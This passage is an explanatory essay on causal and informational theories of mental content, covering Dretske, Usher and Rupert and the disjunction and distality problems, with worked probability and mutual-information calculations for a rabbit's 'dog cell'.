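# Does Co-variation Alone Give Internal States Representational Content?

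## What does it mean for an internal state to represent something?

The representational content of a state of a mind, a brain or a machine is what the state is about. This can be a thing or property, or the way the world has to be for the state to be correct. A belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the milk and the fridge, and it is correct if the milk is there. Philosophers also call this "aboutness" intentionality. The modern discussion of it goes back to the nineteenth-century Austrian psychologist Franz Brentano, who thought it was the distinguishing mark of mental phenomena. How a physical state comes to have content is still an open question.

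Cognitive scientists still use the notion of representation. According to *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025), they usually look for a part of a system that tracks something outside it that is relevant to a task, then try to explain the system's behaviour by what happens to that inner stand-in. This strategy relies heavily on tracking. Many states inside brains and artificial networks co-vary with things outside them, but this may not be enough to make each state about the thing it co-varies with.

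Suppose an experimenter records from one cell in a rabbit's brain and finds that it fires for most dogs and some foxes the rabbit sees, and otherwise stays quiet. The experimenter labels it a "dog cell". Is the firing about dogs? And when a fox sets it off, is that an error, or is the cell just responding as it always does to animals of roughly that shape? Dogs and foxes are common examples in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses a supposed dog representation that foxes also trigger when seen at odd angles, at a distance or in poor light.

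### Vehicles, contents and "features"

The firing of the rabbit cell is an internal state, meaning any measurable condition inside a system, such as a neuron's activity or a pattern of activation across an artificial network. An internal state may or may not represent something. If the firing does, it is the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. The content is what the firing is about, perhaps *dog*. On a road map, the printed lines are vehicles and the layout of the roads is content.

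Vehicles and contents have quite different properties. The firing has a voltage and a duration, but it doesn't have fur, as the dog it represents does. Vehicles also affect one another, as when one cell's activity excites or inhibits the next, and eventually a leg moves. We use contents to make sense of that sequence from the outside, by relating it to dogs and burrows.

Research on artificial neural networks often uses the word "feature" both for a network's internal states and for what those states represent. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In a 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that early layers of an image classifier "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which are parts of the network. The same paper describes neurons that recognise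 "dog related features, including heads", which are in the picture or on the dog.

"The network has a dog feature" can mean that some part of the network responds to dogs, which an experimenter can establish by recording activations. It can also mean that the network represents something as a dog, which an experimenter can't establish from recordings without some view about what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate research into which contents a model has learned to represent from research into which parts or patterns of the network carry those contents (the vehicles). They also point out that machine-learning researchers sometimes use "representation" for any intermediate pattern of activation, whether or not it has a clear job of encoding anything. In that sense every network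 contains many representations, and calling a given pattern a representation tells us almost nothing about it.

### Smoke, sentences and road signs

The word "mean" is ambiguous in a similar way. Smoke means fire, and a sentence can mean that there is a fire, but these are different relations. The British philosopher Paul Grice drew the standard version of this contrast in *Meaning* (1957). One of his examples of what he called the natural sense of the word was "Those spots mean measles." If the patient doesn't have measles, then the spots didn't mean measles, whatever the doctor thought. His contrasting example was three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. Grice called this non-natural meaning.

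Thoughts have the same kind of meaning as the bell. A person can think that Colleen has measles when she doesn't, and the thought is still about Colleen and measles. A theory of mental content therefore has to account for states that can be false, but the most readily available natural starting point, effects that go with their causes, has a kind of meaning that can't be false. For example, when a fox triggers the rabbit's cell, there is no dog, so that firing doesn't mean *dog* in Grice's natural sense.

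Loosening the natural relation, so that the firing counts as a sign of a dog whenever it makes a dog more likely, still doesn't explain how the firing could be false. On this sensible notion of evidence, the firing is evidence of a dog even when a fox causes it, but evidence can be misleading without being false. Wet pavements make recent rain more likely, and when a street-cleaner has wet the pavement, the only error is made by someone who infers that it rained.

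Grice considered a causal account of non-natural meaning, on which a sign means something because it tends to produce some attitude in an audience and to result from that attitude in a speaker. He rejected it with the example of a tail coat. Many people put on a tail coat when they think they are going to a dance, and onlookers correctly conclude that they are, but putting on the coat doesn't mean that the wearer is going dancing in the sense of "mean" that applies to the bell. He proposed instead that, roughly, a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

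That may well be a good account of bells and remarks, but it can't explain how thoughts get their content, because it relies on intentions and acts of recognition, which already have content. Philosophers therefore distinguish derived from underived meaning. A large red octagon at a junction means that drivers should stop only because people have arranged for it to mean that, so its meaning derives from the minds of the people who use it. Thoughts can't all get their content this way, since each would depend on a further thought and the explanation would never end. For that reason Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that at least some mental representations must have underived content. There is some disagreement about whether thought has content before language does. Shea allows that the content of beliefs and desires might derive from public language, and sets such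 states aside to concentrate on simpler ones. The rabbit cell is one of these simpler states, and rabbits have no public language from which its content could derive.

### Co-variation, and what "alone" asks

Co-variation is a reliable dependence between an internal state and something else. The dependence can be causal, lawlike or statistical, and one kind can hold without another, although writers on content switch between them without saying so.

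In the causal form, dogs make the cell fire. Light bounces off a dog, reaches the rabbit's retina, and starts a chain of events that ends at the cell. A lawlike dependence covers not only the causes that have actually operated but also cases nobody has observed, so if a dog were to walk into the field, the cell would fire. Most such regularities hold only under certain background conditions. A tree usually adds a ring each year, so the number of rings varies with the tree's age, but in a bad enough season it may add none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* notes that some theorists tie content to what does cause a state and others to what would cause it. The difference matters for a rabbit that has never met a wolf, because a wolf might make one of its cells fire even though none ever has.

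The statistical form is weaker. It requires only that the firing change the probability that a dog is nearby, even if there is no causal path from one to the other. Suppose the dogs around this warren usually come with a shepherd. Then the firing also raises the probability that a shepherd is nearby, though the rabbit has never seen one and shepherds have no effect on the cell. Statistical dependence is also symmetric, since if firing raises the probability of a dog, then a dog raises the probability of firing. Representation is not, because the cell may represent the dog, but nobody supposes that the dog represents the cell. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier compares two theories that both appeal to what a state is for, one based on causation and the other on statistical co-variation, and concludes that they assign different contents. So the claim that content "is just co-variation" is ambiguous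 until its defender specifies which form of co-variation they mean.

Whichever form of co-variation one picks, it could be sufficient for content, necessary for it, or both. If it is sufficient, any state that co-varies with dogs in the specified way is about dogs. If it is necessary, no state can be about dogs without co-varying with them. Whether co-variation *alone* gives a state content is a question about sufficiency, and much confusion comes from answering it with evidence about necessity.

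People think about the sun's explosion, which is far in the future, and about Harry Potter, who doesn't exist. Neither has ever caused a thought. These cases challenge the idea that a state must have been in causal contact with what it represents, though they less obviously challenge versions about what *would* cause the state. They leave open whether co-variation is enough where it does occur. Philosophers widely agree that causal and informational relations are not sufficient, because tree trunks, smoke and ringing telephones carry information about their causes without representing them. One can accept this and still think, as Shea does, that correlation may be one ingredient of content among several. Early theories, such as those of Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske, already combined causal or informational dependence with further conditions.

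Sufficiency can also fail in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates as the questions of representational status and content determination. A state might co-vary with something and have no content, which seems the right verdict on the tree rings. Or it might have a content that co-variation doesn't pick out. Many neuroscientists would grant that certain cells in a rat's brain represent something, and still want to know what makes them represent a place rather than a day of the week. Shea doubts that the two questions are worth separating and tries to answer them together. Separating them helps with the rabbit cell, because someone could be confident that the cell represents something and have no idea whether *dog* is the right word for what it represents.

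### What a theory of content has to deliver

Philosophers agree more about what a theory of content must do than about any particular theory. One requirement is that the theory give states reasonably definite contents. The rabbit cell's firing depends on dogs, but also on patterns of light at the retina, on the activity of the cells that send it input, and on medium-sized brown furry things. A theory that implied the firing represents everything it depends on would be useless for saying what any state represents. Shea asks only that content be as definite as the explanations that rely on it, so it would be acceptable if the most definite content we could assign to a rabbit's state were *four-legged hunter*.

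A theory of representation also has to allow for error. Many philosophers think a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent. For example, a state can hardly be the belief that today is sunny unless it is false on days that aren't. Error is hard to explain, however, because what makes a state incorrect may play no apparent part in how it works. In Shea's example, a rat's brain cells register where it is. If their firing misplaces the rat, it sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. The firing is incorrect because of the rat's real position, yet that position lies outside the animal and seems to make no difference to how one cell affects the next. Error is a particular problem for theories that identify a state's content with whatever causes it. If a fox triggers a state that is supposed to represent dogs, such a theory implies that the state represents dogs or foxes,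 so it isn't mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

The explanation must also not rely on meanings that are already in place. This rules out a common answer to why someone's concept of a dog is about dogs, which is that it brings to mind pictures of dogs, barking, or the smell of wet fur. Those images are themselves about dogs, so their content would need explaining too. The experimenter's interpretation can't supply the meaning either, because if the firing meant *dog* only because the experimenter reads it that way, its meaning would be derived, like the octagon's. Martínez makes the point with tree rings, which onlookers can use to learn a tree's age even though nothing in the tree reads them. A theory of content aims to explain what the firing represents for the rabbit. No one has shown in advance whether any account in wholly non-semantic terms exists, and Shea, who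 is trying to give one, says that the project has to be judged by its results.

The last requirement is that content should help explain behaviour. Correct representation explains success, and misrepresentation explains failure. If a man misses his train because he thought it was earlier than it was, the size of his error explains how late he reached the platform. Not all behaviour needs this kind of explanation. Martínez describes a way of catching a ball in which the fielder runs so that the ball appears to move at a constant speed, without calculating where it will land. Proponents of that approach suspect that much of cognition works similarly, in which case attributing content would often add nothing to the explanation.

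The fourth requirement is less straightforward than it sounds in the rabbit's case. When the cell fires in response to a spaniel, the rabbit bolts, and the content *dog* explains well enough why bolting was a good idea. When the cell fires in response to a fox, the rabbit also bolts, and that is a good idea too. If the firing means *dog*, the rabbit has mistaken the fox for a dog, and the mistake has helped it survive. If the firing means something broad enough to include both animals, the rabbit made no mistake, and "dog cell" was the wrong label.

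## How could co-variation give a state its content?

Dennis Stampe's *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation* (1977), which set off the recent interest in causal theories, argues against the old view that one thing represents another by looking like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument through a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera when the shutter opened. It would still be of Judy if she had moved and come out looking like nobody in particular.

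Stampe made a related point about photocopies. Someone who has one copy of a letter can work out what is on all the others, but their page is a copy of the original, not of the other copies. Although the copies co-vary perfectly with one another, the causal chain starts with the original.

The twin argument works well against resemblance because it shows that causal history can decide between two things that a picture fits equally well. But it shows little more than that. Being of Judy doesn't amount to making a claim about her, so the photograph gives us no example of a state that is true or false. The photograph also had many causes besides Judy, including the flash and the photographer's finger. The same is true of mental states. A blow to the head might set off the state with which someone usually thinks of dogs, and nobody wants to conclude that the state is about blows to the head.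 A causal theory has to specify which causes count without relying on what the state already means.

### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske, who was Stampe's colleague at Wisconsin, started from information instead of causation. His book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) borrows from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon had developed in the 1940s to help engineers send messages down noisy lines. Shannon's theory measures how much information passes from a source to a receiver, and it doesn't need to mention what any message is about. Dretske wanted a definition of what information a particular signal carries. In Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) it takes this form. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

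P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1.

The vertical bar means "given", and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. So the signal must make it certain that *s* is F, and *k* alone must not. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability that there is petrol is 1.

*Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (Scarantino, 2015) illustrates the role of *k* with an example. Suppose you receive a message that John is neither at the gym nor at the office. If you already know that he must be at the gym, the office or the bar, the message carries the information that he is at the bar. For someone without that knowledge, it carries only the information that he is at neither of the first two places.

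Dretske also required a lawful connection behind the probabilities. If my thermometer reads 72°F, it carries the information that my room is at 72°F, because it wouldn't give that reading if the room were at another temperature. It carries no information about your room, even if your room is also at 72°F, because it would have given the same reading had your room been freezing. Similarly, a telephone that happens to ring whenever a stranger dials some unrelated number carries no information about the stranger.

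This requirement makes information selective in a way that is a little like thought. Suppose that, by coincidence, every sphere in some region is made of plastic. A neural state could depend lawfully on an object's being spherical but not on its being plastic, and it would then carry the information that the object is a sphere but not that it is plastic. Similarly, a person can believe that something is a sphere and have no opinion about what it is made of. Dretske thought that he had found traces of aboutness in voltmeters and thermometers, and that minds differ from these instruments in how they process and use the information they get.

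States that merely co-vary with something are only traces of it, and Dretske didn't claim more. On his definition, a signal can carry the information that there is a dog only if there is a dog. Information in this sense cannot be false, like Grice's natural meaning, from which it descends. A signal also carries more than one piece of information. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both. To explain how beliefs can be false and have more definite contents, Dretske appealed to what a state acquires the function of indicating during learning.

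### Why Dretske demanded certainty

Dretske knew that requiring a signal to give a probability of 1 was demanding, but he gave three reasons for not accepting a lower threshold. To see one of them, suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that an animal is brown and 0.91 probable that it is a dog, but leave the probability that it is a brown dog below 0.9. (If the two are independent given the signal, that probability is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83.) The signal would then carry the information that the animal is brown and the information that it is a dog, but not the information that it is a brown dog.

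His second reason concerns chains of signals. Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the xerox principle, since a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. If a probability of 0.9 were enough to carry information, the principle would fail, because two links of 0.91 can leave the probability between the ends below 0.9. A chain could then lose information even though every link met the threshold.

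The third reason concerns knowledge. If you draw a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the probability that it is red is 0.94, but you don't know that it is red. Dretske thought that having the information that the ball is red should be enough to let you know it, and he could see no probability below 1 at which you would come to know it.

The sharpest early criticism, Suppes's *Probability and information*, appeared in the same journal issue as the précis. Suppes objected that the condition holds only in an idealised world. A lawyer's office that can't say exactly where he is, but knows that he was scheduled to fly to New York yesterday and to be in Washington tomorrow, still has information about his whereabouts. Particle counters give false alarms and miss particles, but it would be absurd to conclude that experiments with them convey nothing. Suppes accepted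 the arithmetic in the first two arguments but denied that it was a problem, because a conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises is less certain than any of them, and information does decay when it is passed along many times.

Dretske anticipated the objection that probabilities of 1 are too rare. Any measurement takes some background as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with the leads, but we ignore these possibilities when we ask what its reading indicates. Dretske called this fixed background the channel conditions, and compared ignoring such possibilities to calling a refrigerator empty even though it contains air and dust. He argued that probabilities of 1 are common enough within the channel conditions.

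This handles demons and pranksters with voltmeters, but it handles ordinary unreliability less well. In Scarantino's example, children ring a doorbell and run away often enough that we can't treat their absence as part of the fixed background. The bell therefore doesn't raise the probability of a visitor to 1. On Dretske's definition, this means it never carries the information that a visitor is at the door, and the same problem affects most of the signals that animals rely on.

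For the reasons Suppes gave, I think the objection from everyday signals is stronger than Dretske's first two arguments. The third argument is better, but it is about knowledge. Anyone who holds that information turns a belief into knowledge, as Dretske still did in the later *Epistemology and Information*, has a good reason to demand certainty. But a theory of content has to explain what a state is about, and a rabbit's state might be about dogs even if it doesn't put the rabbit in a position to know, each time it occurs, that a dog is there.

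### Information as a change in probability

Several philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Scarantino, responded by dropping the demand for certainty. On Scarantino's account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it raises or lowers the probability of that state of affairs, relative to some background data. A vervet monkey's eagle call raises the probability that an eagle is present and lowers the probability that the sky is clear, so it carries information about both.

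The account rests on a distinction about evidence that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew in 1950. When we say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, we can mean that the hypothesis is now probable, or that it is more probable than it was. A positive test for a rare disease may raise the probability of the disease from one in a thousand to one in twenty, a large increase that still leaves the patient very probably healthy. Dretske's definition requires the signal to raise the probability, and to raise it to 1. Scarantino separates the change in probability from the resulting probability and says that a signal's informational content consists of both, for every state of affairs at the source, which makes the content something like a table of odds.

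On such an account, information also need not be true. Scarantino and Piccinini argue in *Information Without Truth* that, in the senses that matter to cognitive science, a signal can carry information about something being so even when it isn't. The doorbell carries information about there being a visitor even on evenings when the children rang it. But the bell is then only misleading evidence, like the wet pavement, and isn't in error the way a false belief is.

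In *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, Isaac (2018) argues that Shannon's theory already contains an adequate account of natural meaning, because statistical correlations among events make some of those events bear content about others. Most philosophers assume that the theory has nothing to do with content. Isaac's position is among the closest in this section to the claim that co-variation is enough, but the content it explains is natural meaning, which gives rise to the problem of error.

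### Picking one content out of many

A set of probabilities covers too many things to be the content of a thought. If the firing of a rabbit's cell changes the probabilities of dogs, foxes, shepherds and dropped sandwiches, a theory has to single out one of them as what the firing represents. The obvious suggestion is to choose the one most strongly connected with the state, which would allow a fox to trigger the state without being what it represents. The theories differ over how to measure the strength of the connection.

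*Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) describes Dan Lloyd's theory as beginning with the simplest measure, on which a state represents the event that is most probable given that state. This measure has a drawback when one of the candidate events is very common. Suppose a nervous animal hears twenty rustles in the grass, one from a predator and nineteen from the wind, and its inner alarm goes off for the predator and for ten of the gusts. Given the alarm, the probability of wind is 10/11, so Lloyd's measure, used alone, would make the alarm represent wind.

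The psychologist Marius Usher proposed a different measure, mutual information, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). Mutual information is Shannon's measure of how much one thing tells us about another. On his account, a concept represents the class of objects most likely, by this measure, to have caused it, even if something outside that class caused it this time. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, explains how to apply the measure to cases like the nervous animal. To decide which of several objects a state represents, we should compare how probable the state is given each object. The alarm is certain given a predator but has a probability of only 10/19 given wind, so it represents predators. To decide which of an animal's states represents a given object, we should instead compare how probable the object is given each state.

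Usher also requires that the object be among the causes of the state, so this is a causal theory with a statistical test added. Unlike many theories, it allows misrepresentation without malfunction. On Usher's account, a brain that sorts noisy inputs into categories will sometimes misclassify one while working normally, and that error is enough for misrepresentation.

A third measure comes from Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*. Rupert is concerned with simple mental symbols for natural kinds, meaning categories such as species and chemical elements that exist whether or not anybody classifies things that way. For each kind K and each symbol *t*, he defines a success rate:

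success rate of K for *t* = (times Ks have caused *t*) ÷ (times Ks have caused any mental symbol at all).

The symbol refers to the natural kind with the highest success rate, whatever share of the symbol's occurrences that kind causes. Perhaps only 5% of a person's thoughts of horses come from meeting horses, and the rest from conversation and daydreams. But when a horse causes that person to think of something, the thought is nearly always *horse*. A cow on a dark night may cause the same thought, but most cows cause the thought *cow*, so their success rate for *horse* is tiny.

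The denominator helps exclude some causes that a thought isn't about. My heart helps cause all my thoughts about horses, since I wouldn't have them if it stopped. But it also helps cause all my other thoughts, so its success rate for any one of them is low. Rupert restricts the principle to symbols that don't get their reference from the thinker's intentions. He suspects that adults may have few such symbols, and offers as a likely example whatever symbol an infant uses in recognising and handling solid objects.

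These measures run in two directions. Some measure how reliably a state indicates something in the world, and others how reliably something in the world produces the state. Rupert calls these "head-to-world" and "world-to-head", and classes his own theory with the second. Chris Eliasmith, who like Usher ties content to the strongest statistical dependence, takes both into account. According to Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, he associates the probability of the response given the stimulus with the observer's perspective, and the probability of the stimulus given the response with the animal's. An experimenter knows what the stimulus is and observes how the cell responds, while the animal has only the cell's response to go on.

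### The rabbit cell in numbers

The rabbit cell shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose that of every 1,000 things the rabbit comes across, 100 are dogs, 100 are foxes and 800 are something else. The cell fires for 90% of the dogs, 30% of the foxes and nothing else. It therefore fires 120 times, 90 for dogs and 30 for foxes. It stays silent for the other 880 things, which are 10 dogs, 70 foxes and the 800 that are neither.

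Given that the cell has fired, the probability of a dog is 90/120, or 0.75, and the probability of a fox is 0.25. The probability of one or the other is 1, up from 0.2 before the firing. So on Dretske's definition the firing carries the information that there is a dog or a fox, but not the information that there is a dog, even when there is one. If there are no foxes in the field today and the receiver knows it, that knowledge is part of the background *k*, and the same firing does carry the information that there is a dog. On Scarantino's account the firing carries information about dogs either way, because it raises the probability of a dog from 0.1 to 0.75. It also carries information about foxes, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

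Mutual information takes more work. It is the uncertainty about some question before looking at the cell, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a yes-or-no question where the probability of "yes" is *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is greatest, at 1 bit, when *p* is one half, and it is 0 when the answer is certain.

For the question "Is it a dog?", *p* is 0.1 before the cell's response is known, and the uncertainty is 0.469 bits. If the cell fires, *p* rises to 0.75 and the uncertainty to 0.811 bits. If it does not fire, *p* falls to 10/880, about 0.011, and the uncertainty to 0.090 bits. The cell fires 12% of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.12 × 0.811 + 0.88 × 0.090, or 0.176 bits. The mutual information is 0.469 − 0.176, or about 0.29 bits.

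The probability that the answer to "Is it a dog or a fox?" is yes starts at 0.2, which gives an uncertainty of 0.722 bits. If the cell fires, the answer is certain and the uncertainty falls to 0 bits. If the cell stays silent, the probability falls to 80/880, or about 0.091, and the uncertainty to 0.439 bits. Since the cell is silent 88% of the time, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.88 × 0.439, or 0.387 bits, and the mutual information is 0.722 − 0.387, or about 0.34 bits. If the cell's content were whatever it has most mutual information with, and "dog or fox" were allowed as a candidate, the cell would represent dogs or foxes.

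The first of these results is odd because uncertainty about whether there is a dog goes *up* when the cell fires, from 0.469 to 0.811 bits. This happens because odds of three to one are closer to even than odds of one to nine. The average reduction comes entirely from the times when the cell is silent. This illustrates Dretske's complaint about using Shannon's quantities in a theory of content. They are averages over everything a channel might carry, and the content of a particular signal can't be averaged.

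There is a version for single signals, which Scarantino uses to measure the information that a signal carries about one state of affairs. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability after the signal and the probability before it:

log₂ [P(*s* | *r*) ÷ P(*s*)].

For "dog" this is log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.1), about 2.9 bits, and for "dog or fox" it is log₂(1 ÷ 0.2), about 2.3 bits, so the order is reversed. On the usual measure of surprise, this quantity is the reduction in surprise, and Weissglass (2020) builds a causal theory of content around such reductions in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*. By Bayes' theorem, it also equals log₂ [P(*r* | *s*) ÷ P(*r*)]. Since P(*r*), the overall rate of firing, is the same for every candidate, this measure ranks candidates by how probable the firing is given each one. Usher recommends that comparison for deciding among objects, and it gives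 0.9 for dogs, 0.3 for foxes and 0.6 for the two together. Following Usher's instructions therefore yields "dog", although the average mutual information is higher for "dog or fox".

Rupert's test also gives "dog", by 0.9 to 0.3, if we treat the firing as a mental symbol and assume that every dog and every fox causes the rabbit to token *some* symbol. The assumption matters because, if the rabbit doesn't notice the 70 foxes that don't trigger the cell, they drop out of the denominator and the success rate for foxes becomes 30/30. Rupert excludes "dog or fox" because it isn't a natural kind, but its rate would be lower than the rate for "dog" anyway, since it is an average of the other two. The restriction to natural kinds is needed to exclude narrower categories. If the cell always fires for a dog in good light, then "dog in good light" has a success rate of 1, and without the restriction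 the test would choose it over "dog".

| Measure | Dog | Fox | Dog or fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given firing | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average mutual information (bits) | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Log ratio for one firing (bits) | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Probability of firing given the category | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The top two rows favour "dog or fox" and the bottom two favour "dog", for the same cell in the same field.

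### What made the approach attractive

People still want some version of the idea to work, partly because it needs no interpreter. Dretske was arguing against cognitive scientists' common habit of treating information as something that minds read into meaningless events. If that were right, information could not help to explain minds. He held that information existed before we did and was "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". The dependence on *k* is a small problem for this claim, because *k* is knowledge, which is one of the things he wanted to explain. He answered that we can trace any piece of background knowledge back to earlier signals, and eventually to signals that needed no background. Scarantino remarks that nobody seems to have worked out the details. His own account uses background data that nobody needs to know, so the information is still there without an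 interpreter, though the amount depends on which data we choose.

The approach also fits how physiologists study sensory cells. They present stimuli, count spikes and describe a cell by what it responds to. Usher points out that neuroscientists already use mutual information to find out what a neuron represents, and he presents his theory as closer to their practice than theories that look to a cell's evolutionary history. Eliasmith (2005) likewise combines a statistical hypothesis about content with an account of neural activity as a code. Usher cites experiments in which Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and found cells in the prefrontal cortex that responded to cats. According to Usher, some of these cells came to respond to animals with long legs instead after the task changed. He concludes that they now represent animals with long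 legs, and most people who record from neurons would probably describe them the same way.

These probabilities can also be measured. A critic might object that we could never count all the merely possible encounters on which they depend. Usher replies that we only need to know which of two probabilities is larger, and that experimenters can use a neutral setting, where the conditions favouring one candidate balance those favouring the other.

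The choice of setting affects some measures more than others. Suppose the experimenter brings the rabbit into the laboratory and shows it dogs, foxes and other things in equal numbers. The cell responds as it did in the field, to 90% of the dogs and 30% of the foxes, so the bottom row of the table doesn't change. But the average mutual information is now about 0.41 bits with "dog" and about 0.32 bits with "dog or fox". By that measure, the cell represents dogs in the laboratory, although it represented dogs or foxes in the field.

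## Why might reliable co-variation not be enough?

Critics of the approach argue that none of the competing measures of co-variation could be the right one, because a state can co-vary with something as reliably as you like and still not be about it. Some of their arguments concern the rabbit cell's mistakes, or its apparent inability to make any. Others concern the many things besides dogs that the cell co-varies with, or how common co-variation is outside cells.

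### Error, and what happens when the foxes leave

Suppose we add nothing to Dretske's strict definition of information, which demands certainty, and hold that the cell represents whatever its firing carries information about. The result is an argument that the cell is never wrong:

1. The firing represents something as being so only if the firing makes it certain that it is so.
2. Therefore, whenever the cell fires, things are as the firing represents them.
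3. A state misrepresents only when things are not as it represents them.
4. Therefore, the cell never misrepresents.

If representing requires being able to misrepresent, the cell doesn't represent anything, because in the field with the foxes its content would be "dog or fox", which is true of a fox as well as a dog. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1984 paper *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* gave the disjunction problem its best-known form, thought it was built into causal theories. Rønning (2008) quotes him in *Naturalizing Meaning* as saying that these theories "have trouble distinguishing the conditions for representation from the conditions for truth".

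Besides foxes, people also mistake wolves and distant sheep for dogs, and there may be no end to the things that someone could take for a dog. Something other than a dog can also cause a thought of dogs without anyone making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs. If every reliable cause of a thought belongs to its content, that thought is partly about the question.

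Suppose a disease kills all the foxes in the region. Only dogs now set off the cell, so the probability of a dog given the firing is 1 and the content has changed from "dog or fox" to "dog", although nothing in the rabbit's eyes, brain or habits has changed. If a fox then wanders back and sets off the cell, the firing isn't an error, because the probability is below 1 again and the content goes back to "dog or fox". Dretske could treat one stray fox as too remote a possibility to count, as he did with pranksters and voltmeters. In that case the background conditions fail when the fox turns up, and the firing carries no information, which still doesn't make it an error.

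A defender can reply that it isn't absurd for content to depend on an animal's surroundings. Many philosophers accept this about people because of the Twin Earth thought experiment, which involves a planet where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. They hold that our thoughts are about water and that our duplicates' thoughts are about the other liquid. But on the usual telling, a traveller who has just arrived from Earth and thinks "that's water" is mistaken. The rabbit can't make that kind of mistake, because its content changes as soon as its surroundings do.

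A better reply is to drop the requirement of certainty. Usher recommends comparing how probable the firing is given each candidate. That probability is 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for foxes, whether or not there are any foxes in the region this year, so the content stays "dog" and a firing caused by a fox is an error. The argument therefore defeats the strict definition but not every co-variation account. However, Usher's measure, like Rupert's, gives "dog" only if we have already excluded narrower candidates such as "dog in good light". We have to exclude these on some basis other than co-variation, because they co-vary with the firing better than "dog" does.

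One could also accept that the content is "dog or fox". That is a reasonable answer for the rabbit, since it bolts from both animals. It is much less plausible for a person, who might see a shape across a field, think "dog", walk closer, and decide that he was wrong because it was a fox. If he had been thinking "dog or fox", he would have had nothing to correct. Mendelovici (2012) objects to this reply on similar grounds in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, arguing that what a state tracks is only part of our evidence about what it represents, and that behaviour, introspection and neurological data might all count against the disjunction.

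### The dog and its image

A dog affects the rabbit's cell through light on the retina. We can call the retinal patterns that make the cell fire "doggish images", and assume for now that the cell fires whenever one occurs and never otherwise. There are then 120 doggish images for every 1,000 things the rabbit comes across, 90 from dogs and 30 from foxes.

The image scores higher than the dog on every measure. When the cell fires, the probability of a doggish image is 1, against 0.75 for a dog. The average mutual information is 0.53 bits for the image, against 0.29 for "dog" and 0.34 for "dog or fox". The log ratio for a single firing is 3.1 bits for the image and 2.9 for "dog". The cell fires with probability 1 given the image and 0.9 given a dog. The mutual information result reflects a general theorem of Shannon's theory. If dogs affect the cell only through the retina, the cell's response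 can't have more mutual information with dogs than with what happens on the retina.

Philosophers call this the distance (or distality) problem. The cell co-varies with the image at least as well as it does with the dog. If co-variation were enough for content, the cell would be about the image at least as much as the dog. But if the cell is about anything, it is about an animal in the field, not a pattern at the back of the rabbit's eye, so co-variation isn't enough. The same problem arises in hearing, where the barking, the vibration of the eardrum and the movement of a small bone in the middle ear are all candidates for what a cell is about, along with the dog.

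Physiologists face the same ambiguity when they describe real cells. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, which respond to a brighter patch next to a darker one. Textbooks describe them as edge detectors. On a pure information view, such a cell simultaneously represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world and a small piece of visual texture.

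The most promising reply is that an animal usually has more than one way of detecting the same thing. Suppose the rabbit hears some of these animals without seeing them, so that 60 of the 120 firings follow a doggish image and the other 60 follow a doggish sound. The probability of a doggish image given the firing is then 0.5, compared with 0.75 for a dog, and the mutual information with the image falls to 0.21 bits, compared with 0.29 for "dog". The dog now scores higher than the image on both measures because it is what the sights and sounds have in common.

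This is an improvement, but it has two limits. First, the measures that run from the world to the head don't change, since a doggish image still makes the cell fire every time and a dog still does so only nine times in ten. Second, a critic can propose "doggish image or doggish sound" as the content. One or the other is present at all 120 firings and at no other time, so this candidate again scores higher than "dog" on every measure. To exclude it, we need a reason to rule out lists, just as we did for "dog or fox". Rupert's restriction to natural kinds would provide one, since patterns on a retina are presumably not a natural kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be the only reply open to him. The restriction limits what the cell can represent before anyone measures co-variation.

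### The frog and the fly

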